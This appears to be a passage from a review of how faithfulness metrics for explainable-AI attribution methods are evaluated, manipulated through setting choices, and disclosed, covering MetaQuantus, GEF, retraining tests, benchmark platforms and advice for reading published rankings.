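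Averaging over datasets can also hide differences, so Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend reporting the values for each dataset beside the overall figure. In their own results, the overall figures alone do not show that KernelSHAP leads on FashionMNIST.

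## Other remedies and how to read a published ranking

MRR leaves the faithfulness test unchanged and averages over its settings. Other researchers have tried to identify which settings are reliable, design tests that depend less on the settings, or get evaluators to disclose more.

### Testing the metric first

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström had already worked together on MetaQuantus, the framework for testing evaluation metrics. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, accept that nobody can check whether a faithfulness score is correct, since that would take a ground truth explanation. But it is possible to check whether a metric behaves reliably. They disturb the image or the network's weights by a controlled amount and see how the metric's scores respond. There are two checks:

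- Noise resilience: the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class, such as noise between −0.001 and 0.001 on every pixel. The scores and the ranking of explanation methods should stay much the same.
- Adversary reactivity: the disturbance is large enough to change the predicted class, such as noise between 0 and 1. The scores should get clearly worse. "Adversary" here means disruptive noise and has nothing to do with a dishonest evaluator.

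Each check produces two numbers between 0 and 1. One comes from a statistical test of whether the scores before and after the disturbance differ. The other is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank on an image after a small disturbance, or the share of scores that get worse after a large one. The metric's overall score is the average of all four numbers, and the best possible score is 1.

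Faithfulness metrics preserved ranks poorly. On MNIST, with six explanation methods, about 30% of ranks stayed the same after the small disturbance under Pixel-Flipping, a version of the AUC test. Under Faithfulness Correlation, which correlates attributions with changes in the output, 19% did. Random ranks would agree 17% of the time. On ImageNet, with three methods, about 71% stayed the same under Pixel-Flipping and about 34% under Faithfulness Correlation, compared with 33% by chance. Faithfulness Correlation therefore ranked the methods for a single image almost arbitrarily, although averages over many images should be steadier.

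A dummy metric whose scores never change gets an overall score of 0.5. It keeps every rank but never responds to any change, so its four numbers are 1, 1, 0 and 0. An overall score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a metric is half reliable. On ImageNet, Pixel-Flipping scored 0.70 and Faithfulness Correlation 0.48.

Hedström and colleagues also used the overall score to choose settings. They tried 12 settings of Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet, combining three fillings with four group sizes, and recommended the best one, which replaces 102 features at a time with the mean. The main attraction of this procedure as a defence is that an evaluator who commits to it can't pick a setting because it favours a particular explanation method. But the 12 settings had similar scores, so MetaQuantus gives little reason to object to using one of the other 11. Hedström and colleagues also warn that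 a reliable metric need not be valid, since it can be consistently wrong.

### Changing the test

In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose a metric called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). It scores how well the explanation and the model align when both are distorted, on the idea that a faithful explanation should change along with the model's behaviour. GEF uses differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, because networks and explanation methods are non-linear and a straight-line distance can misjudge how large a change is.

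Hedström and colleagues also applied GEF to explanations other than heatmaps, including those written by language models and those from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. They used it on text, images and tables.

They describe GEF as threshold-free, so an evaluator has no cut-off to choose. But GEF builds on existing tests that perturb something and measure the response, so somebody still has to decide what to perturb and how strongly. The two manipulation searches would also apply to GEF, since their definitions cover any evaluation with hyperparameters. The benchmarking used tools from MetaQuantus, according to the project's README as copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The evidence for GEF therefore relies partly on the same group's own criteria for a good metric, which test reliability but not validity.

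Another redesign addresses the out-of-distribution problem by training the network on the altered images. In remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the evaluator erases the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains the network again and measures its accuracy. If the explanation method found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall a lot. For many popular methods, erasing the highest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy no more than erasing random ones.

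In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that ROAR is at fault. Explanation methods can give a feature a negative attribution because it is stronger evidence for some other class. ROAR erases the highest-ranked features first, so these features stay in the image. Many of them still carry information about the right class, and the retrained network learns to use it. Accuracy then stays high, so a good explanation method gets a bad score.

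Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and erase the rest, so that high accuracy indicates a good explanation. They start from the original network and retrain only its last layer, using a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training rounds. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

With 90% of each image erased, ROAR ranked three methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) below random erasure on all three small datasets. Of the three, Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and last on MNIST. When Cai and colleagues kept the highest-ranked pixels instead of erasing them, Integrated Gradients came first on every dataset.

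They then combined two tests, one that keeps the most important pixels and one that erases them first. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better:

| Dataset and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
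| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, SwinT | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

On SwinT, a transformer network, Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from random. A smoothed version scored about 30 and ranked first on both ImageNet networks.

Retraining addresses the out-of-distribution problem, but it hardly reduces the evaluator's freedom. The evaluator still chooses the filling and the share of pixels to erase. Retraining adds the choices of whether to keep or erase the top pixels, whether to rank by signed or absolute attributions, and how much of the network to retrain. Keeping the top pixels instead of erasing them moves Integrated Gradients from last place to first on MNIST, and a researcher could cite published work for either choice.

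The evidence is also somewhat circular. Cai and colleagues support their test partly by noting that it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they expected from theory. But Integrated Gradients measures importance relative to a baseline image, and the test uses the same baseline to fill in erased pixels. This may favour Integrated Gradients over methods that use no baseline, much as zero filling favoured it in the linear model that Picard and colleagues studied.

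### Disclosing more

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose an open-source database of benchmark results, built with Quantus and a similar toolkit called OpenXAI. If it stored the scores for every setting, readers could look up a method's scores under settings its developers left out, and recompute the ranks without competitors that looked like padding. But researchers could upload only the results that favour their preferred method. The database would also need a common scale, because raw areas grow with the number of steps.

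*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) introduces something similar, an open benchmarking platform called Meta-Rank. It covers eight explanation methods, six network designs and four datasets, and runs the removal test both ways, removing either the most or the least relevant features first.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card, to accompany any paper that introduces a metric. The card has 12 fields, including the property the metric is supposed to measure, its assumptions, known failure cases, and evidence on how sensitive it is. Another field covers "gaming risk", meaning how an explanation method could score well without being any better. In their example card, for the deletion version of the AUC test, they warn that a method could pick pixels whose removal makes the image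 look unnatural, so that the model's confidence drops for the wrong reason.

The card would make it harder to claim ignorance of a metric's weaknesses. It does little against the manipulation that Wickstrøm and colleagues describe, because it documents the metric once, at its introduction, and not each later use. The template has no field for the settings an evaluator tried or the reason for the final choice. It also has no field for whether high or low scores are better. The example card shows the need for one, since it lists a "high" score as desirable although a low deletion AUC is better.

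A form for individual evaluations could follow the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues, who break a faithfulness test into three parts: which altered inputs to compare, how to assess each comparison, and how to combine the assessments. For the AUC test, the first part would cover the filling and group size, the second the change in the model's output, and the third the area under the curve. An evaluator who filled in all three would leave few choices undisclosed, though readers still wouldn't know what else the evaluator had tried.

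### Deliberate, unintended and conventional choices

A published ranking can favour one method in three quite different ways.

A researcher may run all 18 settings and report the one that ranks a favourite method first. Wickstrøm and colleagues model this case, which is plainly misconduct if the researcher hides the search.

Another researcher may run the test once, see a promising new method come last, and suspect that the noise filling is to blame. Blurring gives a more plausible result, so the researcher stops there and reports it. The suspicion may be correct, but if the new method had come first with noise, the researcher would probably never have questioned the filling. This affects the published table in much the same way as deliberate selection, although nobody meant to deceive.

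A third researcher may copy the setting from an earlier paper and run it once. On MNIST, this researcher would report that Saliency is best under the base setting, but that LRP is best under blurring. The result still depends on the setting, even though the researcher did not try several settings and select one.

Fixing the setting in advance prevents the first two kinds of bias, provided the researcher has not already seen results. It does not prevent the third, which can be detected only from results under other settings. A reader can't tell the three cases apart from the published table alone, so a fragile ranking is not evidence of dishonesty.

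Wickstrøm and colleagues show that manipulation is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Rerunning published comparisons under other settings would show how many are fragile, but not why the researchers chose their settings. Learning why would require records of what they planned or tried.

In X-hacking, a related practice that researchers described at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, an analyst manipulates the model instead of the test. The analyst trains many models, finds several that are about equally accurate, and picks one with the explanation they want, such as one that gives little importance to an applicant's sex. The explanation may be perfectly faithful to the chosen model, so a better faithfulness test would not catch this.

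### Use in arguments about regulation

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, cite Wickstrøm and colleagues as evidence that XAI metrics can be manipulated. They use "manipulation" more broadly, to include explanations that developers optimise for a particular metric and adversarial inputs that make an explanation seem robust. They call for standard metrics that resist tampering and for separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance. They also credit Wickstrøm and colleagues with the point that current metrics do not account for how models change over time, but the 2024 paper does not make that argument.

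Seth and Sankarapu connect all this to Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which they summarise as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable. The article more narrowly requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. It doesn't prescribe an explanation method or a minimum faithfulness score.

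So a manipulated ranking would not in itself breach Article 13. It could matter indirectly, if a provider chose an explanation method because of the ranking and deployers then misread the system's output. Before relying on faithfulness scores, a regulator would have to decide which settings to accept, and the provider would usually know more than the regulator about the effect of each setting.

### Reading a published ranking

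Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) show in *DocXEval* how much a benchmark can disclose. They compared 13 explanation methods on four models that process scanned documents, using 17 metrics and eight datasets, and released their code.

They chose the fillings by a stated rule. For each type of input, such as text or images, they randomly replaced 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the features with each candidate filling and measured how much the model's performance fell. They then used the filling that hurt performance least, reasoning that a larger fall is more likely to come from out-of-distribution inputs than from lost information. The rule is a real safeguard because it doesn't depend on which explanation method wins. But it may not find the best filling, because a filling can also do little harm by leaving most of the information in place.

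Saifullah and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each combination of dataset and model and averaged the ranks. They also tested whether the differences were statistically significant, first across all methods and then between each pair. Their diagrams join methods with a bar when the test can't separate them. On many metrics the bars cover large groups of methods, so much of the apparent order means little. On two metrics, the test could separate few or none of the methods, and Saifullah and colleagues declared both metrics unsuitable.

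Overall, they found Occlusion the most faithful method. Occlusion slides a window over the input, replaces what is inside with a filling and records the change in output. Most of the faithfulness metrics also replace features and record the change in output, and Saifullah and colleagues used the same fillings for the methods and these metrics. Some of Occlusion's lead may therefore come from its similarity to the tests. The ranks are averages over datasets and models, with one filling for each type of input, so they don't show whether Occlusion would stay ahead with another filling.

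An agreed standard setting would be a simpler safeguard than a rule for each benchmark, because everybody would have to report it and nobody could select a more favourable one. But researchers disagree on how far evaluation can be standardised. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, lists both the need for standardised metrics and the importance of context among the seminar's main themes.

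A standard could also lock in a poor test. If the field had settled on black filling, correct explanations of MNIST digits would keep getting bad scores. If it had settled on ROAR, researchers might have abandoned methods that do well when the evaluator keeps the top pixels. A sensible compromise would be to require every paper to use one standard setting, let researchers add others if they give reasons, and revise the standard from time to time.

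Until something like that exists, readers have to judge each ranking from what the paper reports. Four things are worth looking for:

- Settings that the researchers fixed in advance, with a reason that has nothing to do with the results. "Following earlier work" is a weak reason.
- Results under several settings that differ in kind. In tests on seven language models, *ICE* (2026) reports gaps of up to 44 percentage points between ways of removing text, and recommends comparing results across them instead of relying on one score.
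- Margins with some measure of uncertainty, and a random explanation for comparison. In a third of the configurations in *ICE*, explanations did worse than randomised ones.
- The full list of methods that the researchers compared, including any they dropped, and the result for each pair, because average ranks depend on which other methods are included.
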